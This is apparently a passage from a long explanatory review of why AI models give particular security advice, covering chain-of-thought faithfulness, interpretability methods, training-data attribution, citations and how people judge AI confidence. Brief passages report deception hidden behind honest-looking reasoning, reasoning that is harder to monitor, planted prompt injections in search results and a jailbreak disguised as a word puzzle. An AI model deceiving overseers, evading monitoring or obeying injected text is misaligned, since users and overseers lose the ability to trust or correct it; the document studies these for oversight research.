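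Good average results are less reassuring in security because criminals adapt, as they did with the padlock. A criminal who learns that "already approved by your colleague" sways a model can put those words into every email. Bad cases, which were 10 in 100, could then make up nearly all of the scams. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes the average case and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst one.

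Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, recommend continuing to use chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but not accepting them as explanations of a model's behaviour without further checks. This recommendation is consistent with both sets of results.

### A faithful explanation of a wrong verdict

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025) had three small models judge 20 phishing emails and 20 legitimate ones. They hid words in each email to measure how much each word affected the verdict and how much it affected the explanation. Their score compares the two patterns and is 1 when they match exactly.

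| Model | Match between verdict and explanation, phishing emails | Phishing emails detected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 8 of 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 6 of 20 |
| Wizard 7B | 0.12 | 16 of 20 |

The two Llama models based their verdicts and explanations on nearly the same words and missed most of the phishing emails. They also approved every legitimate email, so they seem to have leaned towards calling emails legitimate regardless of their wording. Wizard 7B detected twice as many phishing emails as Llama 2 7B, but its explanations depended on quite different words from its verdicts.

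A study of 40 emails and three old models can't establish a general trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness. The score measures only which words influenced the explanation, not whether the explanation mentions them. But the results do show why the office worker can't treat a consistent explanation as evidence that an email is safe. She'd be better off with Wizard 7B's verdict and no explanation.

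### What a chat user sees of the reasoning

Cue tests on reasoning models mostly examine the chain of thought, which the user may never see. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its full reasoning, but a company that runs a closed model decides what to display. A panel labelled "thinking" may contain only a summary, which could omit the colleague's approval even if the original text mentioned it. Researchers face similar limits. Mayne and colleagues extracted complete reasoning texts from the Qwen 3 models, but for the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models they worked with the number of reasoning tokens.

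A user who sees only the final answer can miss references to a hint that appear in the model's reasoning. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words connected with each hint. On average, such words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young describes this as models suppressing what they had acknowledged, but the prompt asked them to select one option, and an answer that is little more than "C" has no room to mention a hint.

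A short explanation can be more useful than the full reasoning for some purposes. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' explanations helped predictors more than their chains of thought did. The chains of thought averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the relevant reason may have been harder to find in the longer text. The office worker could use the short explanation to guess how the model will judge the next email, but she would have a better chance of finding a mention of her colleague in the chain of thought.

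A model's reasoning can also fail to show which answer it will lead to. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) describes a test in which a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had to recommend either honesty or deception. The researchers cut off each reasoning text just before it revealed the decision and had Gemini 3 Flash predict the outcome. Gemini identified about 97% of the texts that led to honesty but only about 53% of those that led to deception, so nearly half of the deceptive recommendations followed reasoning that looked honest. Its predictions of deception were still informative, although the paper calls the 53% figure no better than chance. The sample was evenly split, so a prediction of deception would have been right about 95% of the time.

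Developers also read chains of thought, usually with the help of software, to catch unwanted behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in safety documents quoted by Gizmodo that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

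## Explaining an answer from the model's internals, training data and sources

Researchers can look inside the network, search the text it was trained on, and examine any web pages it read before answering, instead of relying on the model's own account of its answer. Each method is useful for some questions and not others, and the differences are easiest to see when all three are applied to one piece of bad advice.

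GPT-4 gave Prakash and colleagues password advice that included "Regular Updates", "especially if there's a chance that your password may have been exposed". NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid online services to require periodic password changes, but oblige them to force a change if there is evidence of a compromise. The remark about exposure is therefore still sound, but the advice to update regularly is outdated. Why did GPT-4 include it?

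### Marketing text and its rivals

Prakash and colleagues noticed that the models' answers resembled the language of product websites. They suspected that the training data contained too much promotional text about security products and too little current research, much of which is behind paywalls. They couldn't test this because the developers had not disclosed their training data.

Other explanations fit the same answer. NIST publishes its guidelines for free, so paywalls are a poor explanation for missing this rule. Many people with nothing to sell also repeat the old advice. Hickford, in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration* (2024), told NIST that many security professionals still thought it recommended password expiry, as it had in the 2000s. Hickford asked the agency to add "Passwords SHALL NOT expire", which the final rule does not contain. This is one person's experience,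 but web pages by such professionals could teach a model the same advice that an advertisement would.

Post-training might contribute too, if raters preferred answers that listed more precautions. Or the cause might lie in the conversation, for example if the user mentioned an employer's password policy. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Possible cause | What a test should find |
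|---|---|
| Marketing text | The advice becomes rarer if developers train a model without this text, but not if they leave out the same amount of other text |
| Old rules repeated in good faith | The advice becomes rarer without pages that repeat the old rules, even if all the marketing text stays in |
| Post-training | The chat version gives the advice more often than its base version |
| The question or a retrieved page | The advice changes when the question or the page changes |

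Several of them could be true at once. A company that sells password managers may sincerely believe the old rule and also use it in its advertising.

### Following the computation

Circuit tracing is a method for working out which internal steps led a model to its next token. The main obstacle is that a single artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so its activity means little to a person. *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from Anthropic, introduces a way to substitute more readable components. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They worked in five steps:

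1. They trained a replacement for the model's neurons, made of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers labelled a feature by reading the texts that activated it.
2. They ran a prompt through this replacement and added correction terms wherever its activity differed from the original's. They copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token.
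3. They calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to the next token, then removed the weak contributions. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.
4. They grouped related features by hand.
5. They went back to the original model, suppressed or activated a group of features, and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

The researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features made the model output other state capitals, and replacing the Texas features with California ones made it output "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

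Researchers could use an attribution graph to trace the password answer backwards from the word "Regular". The trace might lead to features for office policies or for lists of safety tips, and they could suppress each group to see whether the advice disappeared. This would show which concepts contributed to the advice, but not whether the model had learned them from advertisements, old official guidance or post-training examples, because an attribution graph contains no record of the training text.

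### Why the model answers instead of declining

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers or declines a question. In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Familiar names activate "known answer" features, which suppress that group. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport instead.

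This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough.

The account is incomplete. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. But the account suggests one reason a model might give outdated advice confidently. Passwords are a very familiar subject, and nothing in the traced mechanism checks whether familiar information is still current. If the same mechanism governs security advice, it would protect users better against invented facts about an obscure product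 than against a well-known rule that is out of date.

### A stated method and a traced one

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When the researchers asked how, it described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The attribution graph instead showed one set of features estimating that the sum was near 92, while another computed that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together, these gave 95.

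Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to do arithmetic in one way and to explain it in another. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe how people add. A model asked why it recommends regular password changes might likewise give the usual argument for that old rule, which is that changes limit how long a thief can use a stolen password. It could give this answer whatever had led to the recommendation.

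Tracing can also show how a user's suggestion affects the reasoning. In one problem, the model had to find the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't calculate, and multiply it by 5. The user suggested that the final answer was 4. The graph showed that the model worked backwards from the suggestion, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. If a user writes "My IT department says to change passwords every 90 days, is that right?", a trace might show whether the model worked backwards from the suggestion to its reasons, while a cue test could show only that the suggestion changed the answer.

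### What tracing leaves unexplained

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model computed. The fifth step matters because the graphs describe the replacement model, which may reach the same output differently from the original.

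A quarter may be too optimistic for security advice, because each graph explains only one token. Many of the published examples concern a single word or number, but the security answers that Prakash and colleagues collected averaged about 335 words, so researchers would have to choose which words to trace.

The password answer is also hard to explain because we need to know why the current rule did *not* appear. Attribution graphs show which active features contributed to a token, but not why other features stayed inactive. When the researchers disguised a dangerous request as a word puzzle, the graphs showed how the model began to comply, but not why it failed to refuse. The researchers had to guess which feature was missing, and when they activated it, the model could refuse at once. They might similarly activate features related to current NIST guidance and see whether the password advice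 changed. If it did, the model had probably learned the current rule but not used it.

The method also does not explain attention patterns, which it only copies, so it could not show why the model drew on the user's suggested answer in the cosine problem.

### Words the model could have written

A newer method produces a list of words for each stage of the computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic summarised in July 2026, calls it the Jacobian lens. At each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a small change in the hidden state $h$ at one token position, $t$, would affect the final layer at that position and every later one, $t'$. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

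$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ estimates its usual effect on the final layer. The model's normal output step turns this estimate into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the hidden state would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point, even if they never appear in this answer. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from how the model uses the state in a particular prompt.

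Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model being asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the lens, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the model's internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the "spider" pattern had helped produce the original answer.

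These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. In another test, they gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked.

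In the password case, researchers could check whether "outdated" appeared in the lens while the model was recommending regular changes. If it did, and strengthening that pattern removed the advice, that would be good evidence that the model had relevant information it wasn't using. They would learn much less if no such word appeared, because Anthropic found that simple factual recall mostly doesn't depend on these patterns, and a familiar password tip may be closer to simple recall than to reasoning. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, which might exclude "password expiration".

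Outsiders can try the method using code Anthropic released or the Neuronpedia platform's demonstration on open-weight models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Finding text that matches

Researchers need the training data to test the marketing hypothesis. The Allen Institute for AI publishes this data for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of it for passages identical to parts of an answer. The largest model's data, including post-training data, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

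The tool first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data and don't cross the end of a sentence. This is fast because the researchers sorted the text in advance, much as a dictionary sorts words. The tool then scores each stretch by multiplying the overall frequencies of its tokens, and keeps the stretches with the lowest scores because they are the most distinctive. A phrase of four common tokens, each with a frequency of 1 in 100, scores $10^{-8}$. A phrase of three rare tokens, each at 1 in 100,000, scores $10^{-15}$, so the tool would keep it first although it is shorter. The tool keeps 23 stretches from a 450-token answer.

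For each stretch of text, the tool retrieves up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer. In a test on 98 conversations, the main search took 4.46 seconds on average. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated the top-ranked document's relevance at 1.82 out of 3 on average.

If an OLMo model recommended changing passwords regularly, a user might see ten matching documents, eight of them from companies selling security products. The user could easily overestimate how strongly this supports the marketing hypothesis. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 pages about passwords, 800 from these companies and 200 from other publishers, and half of each group recommends regular changes. The companies then account for 400 of the 500 pages with the advice, or 80%. But without the company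 pages, half of the rest would still recommend regular changes, so the model might well learn the same advice.

A matching page may contradict the advice. For example, "Experts no longer tell people to change their passwords regularly" contains nearly the whole phrase. A page from which the model learned the old rule may not match at all if it says "rotate your credentials every quarter". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar problem with code. When the names in the code had changed, OLMoTrace could match only short fragments, which many documents shared. On passages of more than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below another method on a measure of how highly each method ranked the true source.

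Liu and colleagues choose text matching because they assume that documents similar to an answer probably influenced it. But they warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is true.

### Finding text that made a difference

A group of documents $S$ influenced the advice if a model trained without it would give the advice more or less often. With $D$ for the full training data, the effect is

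$$\Delta(S) = P(\text{advice} \mid \text{trained on } D) - P(\text{advice} \mid \text{trained on } D \text{ without } S)$$

If a model recommends regular password changes in 60% of its answers, and an otherwise identical model trained without marketing text does so in 35%, removing that text lowers the rate by 25 percentage points. The developer would also need a comparison model trained with the same amount of randomly chosen password text removed instead. If that model's rate were also 35%, the loss of password text in general would explain the drop, rather than the loss of marketing text in particular.

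Training a large model again for every suspect group would be extremely expensive. Influence functions estimate the effect of a single document $z$ without retraining:

$$I(z) = \nabla_\theta \log p(\text{answer})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p(z)$$

Each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ shows how to change the model's weights $\theta$ to make a text more likely. $H$ describes how the training error curves as the weights change. The estimate is positive if counting the document more heavily in training would make the answer more likely, and negative if less likely. Unlike text matching, the method can in principle identify a document that expresses the same advice in different words. But Liu and colleagues say the calculation requires too much computation for trillions of tokens.

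Influence also depends on whether researchers remove documents one at a time or in groups. If 10,000 pages recommend regular password changes, leaving out any one of them will hardly affect the model, though together they may explain the advice. A ranking of single documents could therefore make every page look unimportant, even if the marketing hypothesis were right. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to decide which pages count as marketing and estimate their combined effect.

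### When the model searches the web

Web search adds a possible cause that is much easier to test. As with the FTC banner in the padlock example, an engineer can remove or replace a retrieved page and rerun the question, without retraining anything. The results of 20 runs with each page might look like this:

| Page in the context | Answers that recommend regular changes |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 20 |
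| A company's page recommending regular changes | 19 of 20 |
| NIST's current guidelines | 2 of 20 |

In this invented example, the pages clearly influence the advice. If the result were 12 of 20 in every row, the pages would have no visible effect, whichever one the answer cited. An answer can link to a page that supports it even if the model would have written the same thing without that page. Some services look for supporting pages only after the model has answered. Liu and colleagues describe one example, a feature in Google's Gemini app that highlights parts of a finished answer and shows similar search results.

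A page that influenced an answer may still not support it. The model might retrieve NIST's rule and write, "NIST says you should change your password regularly", with a correct link. A reader who opened the link could find the mistake. A less clear case is "NIST tells users not to change their passwords regularly", which is close to the source, although the rule applies to services and does not forbid users to do anything.

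A link to NIST's previous guidelines would not support the claim that NIST prohibits services from requiring regular password changes. Those guidelines said that services "should not" require them, which is NIST's wording for a practice it discourages. The current guidelines say "shall not", which is its wording for a practice it prohibits.

To measure how well citations support an answer, evaluators have to check each cited claim against the page cited for it and count the claims without citations. If an answer makes ten claims, eight have citations, and six of those citations support their claims, then 75% of the citations are good but only 60% of the claims have support. A service could raise the first figure by citing pages only for the claims that are easiest to support. Neither figure shows whether the model relied on the cited pages.

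Web search also lets criminals influence an answer by planting text for the model to find. Evidence from the model's internals might help detect this. When Claude read search results containing hidden attempts to manipulate it, Anthropic found "injection" and "fake" among the words in the Jacobian lens's output. This doesn't show how often the lens would detect such an attack or raise a false alarm.

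### Who can see which evidence

| Evidence | Developer | Outside researcher with open weights | Chat user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to changed questions | Yes | Yes | Yes, by hand |
| Internal activity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training data | Yes | Only if the developer publishes it | Only through a tool such as OLMoTrace |
| Effect of leaving out training text | Yes, at great cost | Mainly in small models | No |
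| Pages retrieved by a search | Yes | Yes, if the researcher runs the search | Usually only the pages the service shows |

The developer is best placed to test the marketing hypothesis, but access doesn't guarantee an explanation. Anthropic had full access to Claude 3.5 Haiku, yet its tracing method left most prompts without a satisfying explanation.

An outside researcher needs more than open weights to explain why a model gives the password answer. With the weights, she could trace the answer and run the Jacobian lens. If the developer had also released the base version, she could test whether post-training made the advice more common. To investigate whether marketing text led to the advice, she would also need the training data, which OLMo's developers provide. Even if she found that marketing text explained the advice in an OLMo model, GPT-4's advice could have a different cause, because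 the developers may have used different data and post-training.

An ordinary user can ask the question again without mentioning her employer's policy, or paste in the current rule, and see whether the advice changes. These tests only change what is in the conversation, so they can't show where the model learned the advice. But she can check whether the advice is current without knowing its source, by comparing it with the relevant rule in NIST's guidelines, which is two sentences long.

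## How people read confidence and explanations

The user who got outdated password advice from GPT-4 could have checked it against NIST's rule, but she first needed a reason to. In a chat window, that reason usually comes from how sure the answer sounds, how long it is, and whether it cites a source.

Suppose a man receives a text message saying he must pay a small fee before a courier can deliver his parcel. He asks a model whether the message is genuine and gets the answer, "Yes. Couriers often collect customs fees this way, so you can pay through the link." Researchers could measure his trust (how reliable he thinks the model is), his agreement (whether he accepts this answer) or his accuracy (whether his own final judgment is right).

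These don't always move together. Suppose he asks about many messages and the model is right about a share $p$ of them. He accepts a share $a_R$ of its right verdicts and $a_W$ of its wrong ones. A message is either genuine or fake, so rejecting a wrong verdict gives him the right one, and his accuracy is

$$p\,a_R + (1-p)(1-a_W)$$

If the model is right 80% of the time, its wording might affect him like this:

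| Model's wording | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | His accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 95% | 95% | 77% |
| Hedges every verdict | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| Hedges mostly the wrong ones | 90% | 40% | 84% |

When a model hedges every verdict, readers become more sceptical but less accurate, because they reject many correct verdicts. General scepticism would help only if the model were wrong more than half the time. An experiment in which most of the advice is wrong can therefore make distrust look more helpful than it would be in everyday use.

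### What people conclude when an answer shows no doubt

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. The study used multiple-choice questions from MMLU with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions with a small version of GPT-4o. Participants read each question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the paper's illustration, a model is 46% confident in an answer, but a person who reads its explanation is 95% confident in it.

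The researchers defined two gaps. The calibration gap is how much worse people's confidence matches the model's accuracy than the model's own confidence does. The discrimination gap is how much worse people separate right answers from wrong ones:

$$\text{calibration gap} = \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{people}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{model}}$$

$$\text{discrimination gap} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{model}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{people}}$$

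| Model and questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, people's confidence | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right, but little of it reached the people who read the explanations. People were also less well calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

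The choice of questions may have enlarged the calibration gap. The researchers selected questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% of them right. People used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on such a set, even if they read carefully. The choice of questions can't easily explain the discrimination gap, since AUROC depends only on whether people gave right answers higher ratings than wrong ones.

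### Speed and apparent ability

People also judge confidence from cues other than wording. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. In the basic task, participants watched either another person or a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident that agent seemed. The researchers generated both agents' accuracy and response times in the same way, but participants rated the robot as more confident.

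The difference also appeared with general-knowledge questions, but was smaller when the agents judged people's emotions. In the last experiment, the researchers changed what participants believed about the agents' abilities and found that these beliefs contributed to the illusion. A man who has heard that chatbots pass medical exams might therefore think the model is sure about his parcel, although nothing in its reply indicates this.

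Participants also took speed as a sign of confidence, according to Ракурс's *Люди переоцінюють надійність відповідей штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report on the study. Speed is a poor clue with chatbots because it depends on factors such as server load and the length of the reasoning text. A model uses the same amount of computation to produce the token "Yes" whether that token's probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

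WSN (2026), New York University's student newspaper, reports on an experiment in which participants received chatbot answers after two, nine or 20 seconds. Those who waited two seconds were more likely to find the answers less thoughtful, although the chatbot gave the same answers. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, since a quick reply can seem confident without seeming carefully considered. Colombatto and Fleming's participants also mostly watched choices between images, which is very different from reading advice about a scam.

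### Longer explanations

In a second set of experiments, with 179 participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version was a single sentence with no reasons, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than the bare sentence. But the extra text didn't help them identify the right answers. Average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare sentence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Similarly, in Hong and Roth's small study of predictions about GPT-4, explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

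The length of an explanation can be a reasonable clue that a human writer knows the subject, because someone who knows nothing about customs fees will struggle to fill a page about them. A model can write that page easily. It could add three true sentences about import duties to its answer about the parcel without telling the man anything more about who sent the message.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

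Wording can have a very large effect on agreement. Zhou and colleagues tested many phrases in a simulated trivia task:

| Opening of the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean nearly the same thing, but people relied much more often on answers that said "pretty confident". A developer who chooses hedges by their dictionary meaning could easily misjudge their effect.

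Steyvers and colleagues then used a simulation to test whether people would judge answers better if the wording matched the model's confidence. Participants had seen hedges assigned without regard to that confidence, so the researchers kept only the ratings from cases where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed substantially. This is unsurprising, since people followed the wording and the selected wording matched a fairly informative signal. Getting a model to choose such wording itself is harder, and the models in most of the hedging studies did so only weakly.

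People's own answers did not become more accurate in the matched cases. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A person who learns that answer B is doubtful still has to choose between A, C and D, and these participants mostly lacked the knowledge to choose correctly.

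The man with the parcel message can leave the fee unpaid until he finds out whether the message is genuine. The experiment offered no such option, so it may understate how much a well-placed hedge would help him.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 participants answered medical questions. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made participants less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, but their own answers became more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that this was because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

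Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. These hedges may still be useful, but the result suggests that developers should test the exact phrase on people before adopting it, as Kim, Liao and colleagues recommend.

The results on accuracy may differ because people in the medical experiment could open links to sources. But *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiment as evidence that people often don't open such links. The share of wrong answers matters too, as the parcel calculation shows.

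The models in both 2024 studies are old, so the gaps may be larger or smaller now. Newer models might hedge more appropriately or write explanations that reveal more. The findings that people respond to first-person doubt and to length are more likely to last because they are about people, although people's habits may also change as they gain experience with chatbots.

### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

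A person can also respond to doubt by not answering. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, chosen because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

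In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the third of the later experiments, participants saw the advice without asking for it, as users of many search engines now do, and the share of questions they declined fell from 35% to 1%.

Other experiments added small payments. Participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. These are the results from the 843 participants who saw a reminder of the payments before every question, or who took the same test without payments. The shares of wrong answers follow from the other two columns:

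| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payments | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payments | 8% | 16% | 76% |

At these rates, the average participant with payments would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it. When AI was available, the payments made people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately, but these people still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

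People with AI were more confident than people without it, even though they were less accurate. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average without payments was 75.9 out of 100 among people with AI and 29.6 among people without it. Capraro told IBM Think that this looked "more like outsourcing the judgment altogether" than like weighing a second opinion.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong, but the participants didn't know how often it was wrong. Someone who expects a chatbot to know most film details has a good reason to answer instead of declining, and the experiments gave no feedback to correct that expectation. The results are therefore better evidence that people can't detect a confident mistake from its wording than that they use AI irrationally.

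The results also provide little evidence of how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. Some leading models often answered five of the six questions correctly, although all of those tested failed on the hardest one. The researchers didn't include a condition with mostly correct advice or test whether hedges or links to sources would have made people decline more often. According to IBM Think, the paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

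### Confidence labels and source icons

A chat service can also show doubt outside the answer, for example in a label. Warren and colleagues tested such indicators on 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right in half the conditions and wrong in the other half. Some screenshots had no indicator. Others had a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or source icons combined with confident or doubtful wording.

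Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

Participants who saw a confidence indicator rated answers' accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average when the indicator was high and 3.62 when it was low. Their ratings also averaged 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. The indicator, which was assigned regardless of correctness, therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Both effects were small, and many people rated the wrong advice to water a snake plant every day, or to take a fivefold overdose of a drug, as fairly accurate.

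Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Indicators may still help people before they learn the outcome. A "30% confidence" label gives the man no new information once he learns that the parcel message was a scam, but seeing it earlier might have stopped him from paying. The experiment measured only ratings, so it can't show how often that would happen.

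Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell further when a wrong answer came with a high-confidence indicator. They conclude that developers should prefer cautious indicators. However, people who saw high confidence generally started with more trust, so their trust had more room to fall.

People also interpret percentages differently. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some thought that 85% confidence meant an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. Even a perfectly calibrated 85% could increase her over-reliance.

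The team also surveyed 1,000 American users about how they verified answers. Looking for more information online was among the most common methods. Asking the chatbot for its confidence and comparing several chatbots were the least common, so few people would see when models disagree, which can reveal a mistake.

### Sources that people open and contradictions they notice

Source icons in a screenshot can make an answer look well supported, even though nobody can open them. Usable sources may help people judge the answer. The 2025 paper *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that sources reduced over-reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones. This is better than a general fall in trust, which would also reduce reliance on right answers. The paper cautions that broken links and poor sources would presumably not have this benefit.

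The same paper found that explanations have an important effect on how much people rely on an answer. It recommends judging explanations by whether they help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. An explanation that people find fluent and satisfying could fail that test, and the length effect that Steyvers and colleagues found is one example.

Contradictions within an explanation are another cue that an answer may be unreliable. Suppose the model tells the man that couriers never ask for payment by text message, then concludes that his message is genuine. He can see that something is wrong without knowing anything about couriers. A developer who trained the model to write smoother explanations might remove this contradiction but leave the wrong verdict, and the man would have less reason to doubt it.

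Hedges might also encourage people to check sources. Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* reports a pilot study in which people checked the source of 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of answers that didn't. After checking, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

The study had only six participants, and its figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that when participants hadn't opened the source, they accepted about 99% of answers if the source was unrelated but only about 62% if it matched. They should have had little reason to treat the two so differently without looking at the source. It is plausible that a hedge prompts people to check, but testing this would take a much larger study.

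### Learning from mistakes

People might learn from experience which assistants to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* using reasoning questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants first answered the questions alone, then discussed five of them with a model for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed some models to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

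| | Persuaded by the always-right model | Persuaded by the always-wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

People learned to tell the two models apart only when they received feedback. Without feedback, there was a 10-point difference in favour of the wrong model, but Jones and colleagues don't treat it as a real advantage. People generally relied on the models a lot at first and became more sceptical only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In a separate experiment with feedback, people relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time.

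These models argued for false answers on purpose, unlike an ordinary chatbot with outdated information, and the conversations were few and short. But the need for feedback is a serious problem for security advice, because people often never find out that an answer was wrong, as in the padlock example. The man could use the same assistant for years and still not learn how often it is wrong about scams.

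### What carries over to security questions

None of these experiments was designed to study security advice. Their questions covered films, medicine, gardening, trivia and various school and university subjects. MMLU includes computer security, so Steyvers and colleagues may have used a few such questions, but they didn't report separate results for them. The closest evidence from security is the Google survey about the padlock, in which people read much more into a sign of safety than it meant, though that survey tested a browser icon rather than a model's wording.

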